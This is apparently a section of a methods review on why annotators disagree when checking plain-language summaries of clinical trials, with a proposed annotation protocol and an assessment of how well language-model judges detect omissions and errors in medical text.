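Suppose two annotators check this plain-language summary of the drug A trial: "In older adults with diabetes, drug A lowered blood sugar more than a dummy pill did." They could disagree for at least four reasons, each needing a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | One annotator accepts "blood sugar" for HbA1c and the other calls it vague, because the guidelines don't cover everyday names | A written rule |
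| Missed text | One annotator overlooks "dummy pill" and marks the comparator as missing | A second look |
| Different views of what detail is needed | One annotator thinks patients need to know about the kidney disease and the other does not | A list of required details for a named reader |
| Different views of severity | Both notice that the summary omits episodes of low blood sugar, but only one thinks this is a major fault | Both grades, each with a reason |

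A low kappa does not show which of these causes is to blame, so someone has to read the disagreements.

### How the FACTPICO annotators trained

Joseph and colleagues changed their procedure twice because their two medical students kept disagreeing. After a pilot, the training went like this:

1. Both students rated the same 30 summaries, and their agreement on the PICO elements was low.
2. The researchers studied the disagreements and wrote clearer, more detailed instructions.
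3. The students independently rated those 30 summaries again, along with 30 new ones. Agreement improved, but they still differed substantially on population and outcome.
4. The researchers showed them the summaries from the second batch on which they had disagreed most, and asked them to reach a consensus on how to rate these.
5. The students independently revised their earlier ratings in light of the discussion, then rated 15 new summaries without discussing them.

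The table gives Randolph's kappa for all 75 summaries and for the last 15. The other two columns show how many summaries the students must have agreed on to produce those kappas.

| Element | Kappa, all 75 | Kappa, last 15 | Agreed, first 60 | Agreed, last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.47 | 0.56 | 35 (58%) | 10 (67%) |
| Intervention | 0.59 | 0.80 | 39 (65%) | 13 (87%) |
| Comparator | 0.63 | 0.73 | 42 (70%) | 12 (80%) |
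| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 | 39 (65%) | 11 (73%) |

Joseph and colleagues conclude from the higher kappas on the last 15 that the discussion worked. It may well have, but the kappas are weak evidence for it.

The improvement amounts to very few summaries. The students agreed on population in ten of the last 15 summaries. At their rate for the first 60, they would have agreed on about nine. That one summary accounts for the whole difference between kappas of 0.47 and 0.56. Across all four elements, they agreed on 65% of ratings in the first 60 summaries and 77% in the last 15. If every rating were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the four ratings of one summary are related.

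Both kappas also describe agreement after the discussion, because the students had revised their ratings of the first 60 summaries following it. The comparison therefore can't show how much the discussion changed agreement. If anything, the revised ratings should have agreed more, since the students had already discussed some of those summaries. The natural baseline would be agreement on the original ratings of the first 30, but the paper describes it only as low.

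The study also had no control group, so the improvement could have come from practice or the new instructions rather than the discussion. The students never discussed how to rate the reported findings, and their kappa for that question was 0.47 across all 75 summaries. Reporting it separately for the first 60 and the last 15 would have provided a control without any new ratings. If agreement on the findings had risen as much as agreement on the PICO elements, practice would be the more likely explanation.

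### A randomised test of calibration

In calibration, annotators practise on the same texts, compare their answers and decide how to use the labels before the real work starts. The two physicians who annotated *PERCS* did this, but the paper reports their agreement only after calibration, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of training in a small controlled study, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*. Their raters judged how likely a trial's methods were to have distorted its results. This task differs from checking a summary, but it also involves comparing a trial report with written criteria. Four doctoral students with no experience of the task attended the same one-hour lecture. Two of them, chosen at random, then received further training, for a total of about eight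 hours. These two received detailed instructions and practised on ten articles, discussing their answers with an experienced rater after the fifth and the tenth. The other two received only optional reading. All four then rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain on six items.

| Weighted kappa across the six items | Lecture and optional reading | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
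| Between the students' consensus and experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

Training made the students agree with each other almost perfectly, but their agreement with the experienced raters was significantly better on only two of the six items. The gap was largest on whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received which treatment. On that item, the two trained students agreed with each other on every trial, but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41, even though one of those raters had trained them. The students had apparently learned a shared rule that differed slightly from the experts' rule.

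With only two students in each group, one careless person could account for much of the difference. Even so, the study exposes a weakness in FACTPICO's approach. Two annotators who discuss their disagreements may develop a shared understanding that nobody else could get from the instructions. Da Costa and colleagues could detect this because they had outside raters to compare with. An annotation project could check for this by giving the final instructions to a third person who wasn't in the discussions.

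### Three rounds, four hours of meetings and a kappa of 0.12

Training did not produce good agreement in *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the same two researchers as FACTPICO. Five clinical experts checked medical claims that patients had made on Reddit. For each claim, they read ten software-retrieved abstracts of randomised trials and judged whether each was relevant. They then gave a verdict on the claim, from "refutes" to "supports", or answered that no abstract was relevant.

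The researchers revised the task after each of the first two rounds. They clarified the labels, removed claims that no trial could ethically test, and stated the population, intervention and outcome of each claim. They also met with the experts in every round, for four hours in total. In the final round, which covered five claims, Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for whether an abstract's intervention was relevant, 0.42 for its population, 0.20 for its outcome, and 0.12 for the verdict.

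The last figure makes the experts look more divided than they were. Of the 25 verdicts, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", and the experts were unanimous on three of the five claims, so two experts must have given the same verdict at least 68% of the time on average. Kappa is low because one answer was so common. But the experts mostly agreed that there were no relevant abstracts to judge, and they disagreed about the verdict on only two claims. The explanation of why experts disagree therefore rests mainly on what they said in the meetings.

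Joseph and colleagues say experts disagreed partly because patients' claims were underspecified. For example, a patient with ADHD had heard that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods. Experts also disagreed because severity is subjective. Another patient had read that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems. If the patient meant relief within days, the claim is false, but one expert might call this a minor inaccuracy because the juice could help slowly, while another might call it serious because it promotes a quick fix that doesn't work.

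In the meetings, experts often accepted each other's reasons as valid but still chose different labels. In an earlier round, for example, two experts considered a claim that prednisone, a steroid, reduces kidney inflammation in lupus. Both noticed that nearly all the trials had given steroids to both groups. One concluded that no abstract could test the claim because there was no group without the drug, while the other concluded that the abstracts partially supported it because steroids were evidently part of the usual treatment.

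 These two experts agreed about the trials and disagreed about what "supports" means. A written definition would probably have settled it.

Checking a summary is easier because the annotator has one fixed source instead of ten abstracts of doubtful relevance, and can label an ambiguous phrase as vague rather than guess what a patient meant. FACTPICO's higher kappas are therefore not evidence that its training was better. Its annotators still had to separate slight inaccuracies from severe ones, the kind of choice that divided the clinical experts.

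### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions remove disagreements between neighbouring grades, but annotators can still disagree about what counts as a "yes". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether chatbots' answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians could only choose "met" or "not met", but they still disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Since 77% of all the labels were "met", two physicians answering randomly at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases, so the observed rate corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

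Differences in how strict individual physicians were explain little of the disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing the most unusual annotators would therefore have barely reduced disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

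| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed no more than usual when the medicine was uncertain, but about twice as often when the conversation was missing information. The closest equivalent in a trial summary is probably not saying who the summary is for, which leaves annotators to guess which details matter. Specifying the reader is easy but may not help much, because the categories in the table explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

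### Follow-up reasons and written rationales

Follow-up reasons like those in Shaib and colleagues' survey show whether two annotators who chose "underspecified" meant the same gap. They don't explain why another annotator chose "accurate", because that annotator never saw the follow-up question. He or she may have missed the gap or thought it unimportant, and these need different remedies. It would be better to ask every annotator whether the summary gives a specific detail, such as the sample size, and then whether its omission matters.

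A written rationale for every rating, as in FACTPICO, can show whether the annotator made a mistake or has a different view of what a summary needs. For example, "The control group isn't mentioned" is a mistake if the summary mentions a dummy pill, while "The number of participants isn't important to patients" is a view about what detail is needed. Rationales take time to write and read, though, and they don't change any labels unless someone acts on them.

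In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' reasons for their labels to check for mistakes. In this non-medical task, four annotators read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could choose more than one label and gave a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons for 500 pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

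Annotators did not endorse about 11% of their own earlier reasons for their labels. In one pair of sentences, the first put the price of a newspaper insert at "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for doing so, presumably because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it later endorsed their own reasons for it.

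| Labels included | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own author still accepted the reason | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because discarding labels that most other people reject is bound to increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative because each annotator judged their own reasons, although they could see everyone else's. Some pairs still had more than one label after both checks, so the method removed mistakes without forcing everyone to agree. However, it took a lot of time, with each annotator spending about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

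This method would suit trial summaries well because many of the annotators' mistakes are obvious on a second look. For example, an annotator who marked the comparator as missing would probably withdraw the label after reading a colleague's note that "dummy pill" means placebo.

### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, another person reviews the cases on which annotators disagree and decides the label. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this on chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The first annotators, who included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, marked sections of the answers that contained errors. GPT-5 also searched for errors because people might overlook some. The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudication, and in nearly all of them the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. A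 medical expert and a fact-checker each reviewed these sections, and the fact-checker looked for published evidence.

Measured against labels that included the medical experts' decisions, an individual first-pass annotator caught only 21% of the faulty sections. In the disputed sections, the annotator had usually seen no error where the expert saw one. Not all the misses were trivial, since medical experts initially reported a major error in 35% of their judgements. Much of the apparent difference of opinion may therefore come from annotators missing text. A majority vote is a poor remedy because it discards any error that two of three annotators overlook.

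Adjudicators disagreed too. Pairs of medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections:

| Pair's judgements | Sections |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 90 |
| Neither found an error | 2 |
| Only one found an error | 22 |

The two experts agreed on 81% of the sections, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because "no error" judgements were so rare. When one expert judged that a section had no errors, the other agreed only 15% of the time (4 of 26 judgements). A single adjudicator's "no error" judgement is therefore not reliable enough to treat as the truth.

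The adjudicators first judged each section unaided, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5 and could change their minds. The comments help an expert who has overlooked something, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment can be wrong. The adjudicators' judgements were recorded before and after they read the comments, which at least shows how often a wrong comment might have swayed them.

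Adjudication should work better for trial summaries when the abstract contains the answer. Medical experts in this study needed more research for 12% of their judgements, because they were checking facts about the world. An adjudicator can see without research that an abstract gives a dose of 10 mg and a summary gives 100 mg. But an adjudicator who decides whether patients need to know about the kidney disease is only adding a third opinion. It would be better to turn that decision into a rule and apply it to every summary.

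### When to keep the disagreement

Researchers usually reduce several labels for the same item to one before they publish. This is right when the abstract supports only one answer. If one annotator misses a wrong dose, readers of the published data should not conclude that experts are divided about it.

Disagreement is worth keeping when both annotators have read the text correctly, followed the instructions and still stand by their reasons. This applies mainly to severity ratings. Suppose five doctors grade a summary's omission of low blood sugar episodes, and three call it major and two call it minor. A majority vote would record "major", the same result as if all five had agreed, but a developer deciding which errors to fix first would want to know about the split.

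Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar argument about testing models. If researchers keep only one label per case, a model that sides with a minority of physicians looks the same as a model that is wrong. But 94.1% of their cases had just two physicians, so nearly every disagreement was a tie. With two annotators, researchers can see that opinions differ but not how they are distributed, so those who want to preserve views about severity need more annotators for that question than for the others.

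Some disagreements between annotators come from slips or misread instructions rather than real differences in judgment, so keeping all of them would be a mistake. Publishing each annotator's labels and reasons alongside a final label lets other researchers choose which labels to use.

### A protocol for the drug A trial

The protocol below combines these remedies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a team wants to check several hundred plain-language patient summaries of trials, including the drug A trial.

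1. **Name the reader and list the required details.** For drug A, the list could be: aged 60 or over, type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, the drug's name, 24 weeks, placebo, average blood sugar and episodes of low blood sugar. Someone writes the list from the abstract before seeing any summary.
2. **Ask about each detail separately.** Annotators answer "stated", "stated vaguely", "not stated" or "contradicted", and highlight the words they relied on. They also highlight any unsupported statement.
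3. **Work out the labels from the answers.** The team, not the annotators, converts the answers into "missing", "underspecified" or "inaccurate". An element can be both underspecified and inaccurate.
4. **Calibrate, then test on new summaries.** Two annotators independently check 30 summaries, and the team publishes their agreement before any discussion. They then discuss the disagreements and turn each decision into a written rule. Both check 100 new summaries from the same random sample, as does a third person who has only the written instructions. If true agreement is 80%, 100 summaries will measure it to within about 8 percentage points, compared with about 20 for 15 summaries.
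5. **Take a second look.** After a break, annotators see the conflicting answers and reasons without names, and can withdraw their own. The team keeps the original answers.
6. **Adjudicate what the abstract can settle.** An adjudicator judges the remaining factual disputes before reading anyone's comments. The adjudicator also checks a random sample of summaries on which the annotators agreed, because both may have missed the same error.
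7. **Grade severity last.** At least five people with medical training grade each fault for the named reader and give a reason. The team reports how many chose each grade.

For the summary at the start of this section, the annotator who overlooked "dummy pill" would withdraw that answer at step 5. The annotators would use the list to settle their argument about kidney disease, and would mark the population as underspecified. A rule from step 4 could allow "blood sugar" as an everyday name for HbA1c, but the outcome would be underspecified because the summary leaves out episodes of low blood sugar. If three doctors called that omission major and two called it minor, the team would publish the split.

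The weak point is that the list could omit something patients care about. Before using the list, the team should ask some people with diabetes and kidney disease what they would want to know about the trial.

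## Whether language models can apply the same categories

Shaib and colleagues' annotators spent 15 to 20 minutes on each trial, so checking 1,000 trials would take one person at least 250 hours. Researchers would therefore like to give some of the work to a model judge, a language model that finds or grades errors in another text. Models are already useful for checking whether a summary contains a particular detail. They are much worse at noticing that something is missing when they have no list of details to check, and at deciding whether the omission matters.

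### Early tests on trial summaries

Joseph and colleagues compared automatic checks with the ratings their two medical students had given FACTPICO's 345 summaries. They tested four older metrics and four language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral. Each model read an abstract and its summary and answered mostly the same questions as the students.

They also had GPT-4 do the task in two stages:

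1. GPT-4 extracted the PICO elements from the abstract and from the summary. It also extracted the results from the summary, since earlier researchers had already marked those in the abstract.
2. GPT-4 compared the two sets of extracts and rated each element.

If a summary of the drug A trial left out the comparator, the first stage would extract "placebo" from the abstract and nothing from the summary, so the second stage would only have to detect the missing value.

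The table compares GPT-4's and the students' ratings of each element. Spearman's correlation is 1 if both sets of ratings put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Element | GPT-4, whole texts | GPT-4, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Reported findings | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Population | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Intervention | 0.25 | 0.25 |

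The two-stage method helped with the comparator and the population but not with the findings, perhaps because short extracts leave out context. The three smaller models were close to useless, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.17.

The low figure for the intervention is surprising, because the students agreed more about interventions than about any other element. A likely reason is that most summaries described the intervention well. If nearly every summary gets a 4, a judge has little difference in scores to reproduce. Descriptions of the comparator varied more in quality, and a missing comparator is easy to spot when the extracts are side by side.

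Most of the metrics looked better when Joseph and colleagues averaged scores for each summarising model. The last column gives each judge's correlation with the students' average ratings of individual summaries.

| Who rated | Alpaca's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Llama-2's summaries | Correlation on single summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-4, whole texts | 3.61 | 3.53 | 3.15 | 0.62 |
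| GPT-4, two stages | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2 | 3.38 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 ranked the three systems correctly even though its ratings of single summaries were almost unrelated to the students'. Averaging over 115 summaries cancels much of the random error, so even a slight tendency to rate better summaries higher can produce the right ranking. With only three systems, a random guess would also get the order right one time in six. Some of the older metrics had another advantage because they reward overlap with the source, and Alpaca, the top system, copied heavily from the abstracts.

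A language model might therefore help a developer choose between systems even if it can't identify which summaries an editor should fix. The absolute scores are also unreliable. GPT-4 rated its own summaries 0.2 points higher than the students did when it read the whole texts, and 0.44 points lower when it used two stages.

### Planted omissions in clinical notes

More recent evidence on omissions comes mostly from clinical notes. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers made 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had an error introduced by removing, adding or altering a fact. A judge read the transcript of the consultation and scored each note separately. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

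The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT-family model. The versions covered every combination of three choices: whether to check only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

| Planted error | Range across the eight versions |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 0.79 to 0.94 |
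| Omission | 0.50 to 0.63 |

A Gemini model showed the same gap on two of the versions.

These scores overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one note and no intact copy to compare it with. When shown single notes, the version that scored best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that chance could explain.

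The likely reason is that an omission leaves the judge no words to look up in the source. The paper cites *AbsenceBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025), in which models found text inserted into a document far more easily than text deleted from it. Models did much better when placeholders marked the deletions, but nobody can add placeholders to a summary without already knowing what is missing.

### Why rewording and voting did not help

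Most changes to the judge made it flag more or fewer notes without making it better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Asking a yes/no judge to also check for missing information raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised the share of complete notes it flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%.

Asking the judges eight times and taking a vote, instead of asking once, raised the paired score on omissions by only 0.036 on average. Voting corrects random errors, but these judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time. Software that rewrote the prompts did no better. Its largest gain came on the notes used to choose between prompts and disappeared on new notes.

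One rewording, an explicit instruction to report omissions, did raise detection from 13.1% to 25.6% while false alarms stayed at 12.1%, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the incomplete notes.

What worked better was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. The researchers built this into a procedure with four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
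2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

They also tested a single prompt, which the optimisation software had written earlier, that told the judge to list the facts and then check them. It worked well only when the judge had room to reason.

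| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt is cheaper and finds more problems, but it returns only a score. The four-step procedure identifies the missing fact, which is far more useful to an editor.

The list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many incomplete notes as applying a threshold to the average, at the same rate of false alarms.

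Both methods still missed most of the incomplete notes. People may do no better. In a study the paper cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions, although that was a different task. Like other recall checks, the four-step procedure is poor at finding false statements, so a team would need a precision check as well.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either, where the four-step procedure flagged 22.4% of the notes in which a review panel had confirmed no errors. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the panel could have missed omissions. Even so, a hospital would have to recalibrate the system on its own notes.

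Trial summaries should be easier to check this way because an abstract is much shorter than a consultation and PICO already provides the outline of a list. But the study did not test this.

### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

A model that finds a gap must still judge whether it matters. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini as judges of chatbots' answers to health questions. The probability that a judge would rate a random complete answer above a random incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding examples to the prompts made the judges flag more answers but did not improve this probability.

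Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often had different gaps in mind:

| Reasons for calling the answer incomplete | Share of shared verdicts |
|---|---|
| The same main concern | 24.6% |
| Partly overlapping | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge identified missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe. Both points are sensible, but a chatbot that revised its answer on the judge's advice would still omit the clinician's warning.

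These percentages are rough, because GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons and was also one of the judges. They still show why agreement on a label is weak evidence that a judge can replace an expert. For example, a doctor and a model could both label the population in a summary of the drug A trial as underspecified, the doctor because the summary omits kidney disease and the model because it omits the participants' sex. Researchers who test a judge should compare both its labels and the details it names with an expert's.

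### Learning what matters from human summaries

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to learn which information is important from what clinicians had included in past summaries. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes the clinician's summary would cover. For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences in the notes, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100. Any of these sentences that the summary does not cover are candidate omissions.

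Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did the same for a comparison system that differed only in using GPT-5 mini to judge each sentence's importance.

| Clinicians who confirmed the omission | Importance learned from past summaries | Importance judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
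| Both | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

The learned ranking was clearly better, but the clinicians disagreed about half of the 141 omissions. They also saw a model-written explanation of each candidate's context, which may have influenced them. Lin and colleagues did not ask anyone to search the full records, so how many important omissions both systems missed is unknown.

Researchers could try the same approach on trials, using human-written summaries to train a model on which details from an abstract people keep. But the model would also learn the writers' bad habits. If writers often leave out the comparator, the model would learn to treat it as unimportant.

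Language models need at least written criteria to grade severity consistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models graded the importance of the same details without such criteria, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.18). Two different models given a written rubric reached 0.66, but on a different set of details. Consistent grades can still be too harsh. A physician on the research team regraded ten missing facts that the system had graded as critical. The physician at first considered only one critical and raised that to six after considering more context, but thought all ten mattered clinically.

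### Checking one fact at a time in medical evidence

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports the recent test closest to checking trial summaries. Its judges checked the atomic facts in AI-written conclusions for precision and recall, using Cochrane reviews as the trusted source.

Two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared labels from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with the doctors' labels, and GPT-5.4 mini did best.

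| Check | Kappa between the two doctors | Average kappa between GPT-5.4 mini and each doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. It did better on recall, the check that exposes omissions, than on precision. This fits the results on clinical notes, because the judge was given the fact to look for and did not have to work out what was missing.

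The figures are probably slightly optimistic. The researchers tried many prompts and settings and reported scores for the best ones on the same facts they had used to choose them. The choice of settings mattered, since allowing more reasoning lowered the judge's F1 score for precision from 0.84 to as little as 0.71. The precision set had only 19 contradicted facts, too few to show how reliably the judge finds false statements.

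One of the judge's recurring mistakes was to treat equivalent clinical wording as a mismatch. According to one AI-written conclusion, antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The Cochrane review had found that antibiotics did not help with persistent symptoms of the common cold. Both doctors thought the review supported the conclusion, but the judge rejected it because the review did not mention "rhinosinusitis" or "longer-term symptom duration".

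This tendency would be a serious problem for plain-language summaries, because their writers replace clinical terms on purpose. A judge might mark "average blood sugar" as a failure to report HbA1c. Summaries that copied the abstract would then score higher than those that explained it, much as Alpaca's did in FACTPICO. A list of accepted everyday names would help with common terms, but someone with medical knowledge would have to write it.

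### Better definitions for the model

In *EVISTREAMS*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) studied a task that resembles the first stage of the two-stage method. Their software extracts details such as sample sizes, treatments and outcomes from full study reports for systematic reviews. A reviewer describes each detail in a form, which can also include hints about where to look, examples, and rules such as reporting the number of participants analysed rather than the number enrolled.

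Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on 125 studies, most of them trials. F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for forms about patients, from 0.79 to 0.92 for treatments, and from 0.75 to 0.87 for outcomes. The choice of model made little difference.

Adding hints, rules and examples to the bare description improved the results in 40 of 51 comparisons. The median gain in F1 was only 0.014. The average was 0.049, but much of that came from one form, on diagnostic tests for oral cancer, where Claude's F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.72. Kosuri and colleagues had refined the definitions on papers from the same collections, so a team starting on a new topic might gain less.

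They also reviewed 1,003 mismatches between the models' answers and the reference data, in a sample weighted towards difficult cases. Only 30% were the models' mistakes. Most of the others came from errors in the reference data, unwritten conventions or ambiguous fields. A team whose model judge disagrees with its experts should therefore check the experts' labels and the instructions before concluding that the model is wrong.

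In 63 of the genuine mistakes, a model answered "not reported" although the report stated the value plainly. This error would be especially harmful in a judge, because a judge that missed a detail in the abstract would excuse the summary for leaving it out.

### Which checks to hand over

| Task | Who should do it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Extract PICO details from the source | A model, with an expert checking the list | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026 study) |
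| Check whether the summary states a listed detail | A model, with an expert checking a sample | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash (2026 study) |
| Find false or unsupported statements | A model, with an expert confirming what it flags and checking a sample of the rest | The same three, and a GPT-family judge on clinical notes (2026 studies) |
| Decide whether different wording means the same thing | An expert | GPT-5.4 mini (2026 study) |
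| Find omissions without a list | Not a model working alone | A GPT-family judge, Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini (2026 studies) |
| Decide which details a reader needs and how serious an error is | An expert | GPT-5 mini and others, on clinical text (2026 studies) |
| Check explanations that are not in the source | An expert | None in these studies; Joseph and colleagues left this for later work |

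Several of these judges were small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better. The last two expert tasks would still be hard for a much stronger model, because the abstract does not contain the answers.

For the drug A trial, an expert could approve a list of eight details once, and a model could then check any number of summaries against it. The model should quote the words that state each detail, so that a person can confirm its answer in seconds. When the model answers "not stated", it has no words to quote, so the expert should spend more time checking those answers.

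A team can test its judge before relying on it by deleting details from good summaries and counting how many deletions the judge detects. It should include untouched summaries to measure false alarms, and reread every edited summary to check the deletion. In the clinical notes study, 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because the fact was still there in other words or the note no longer read naturally.
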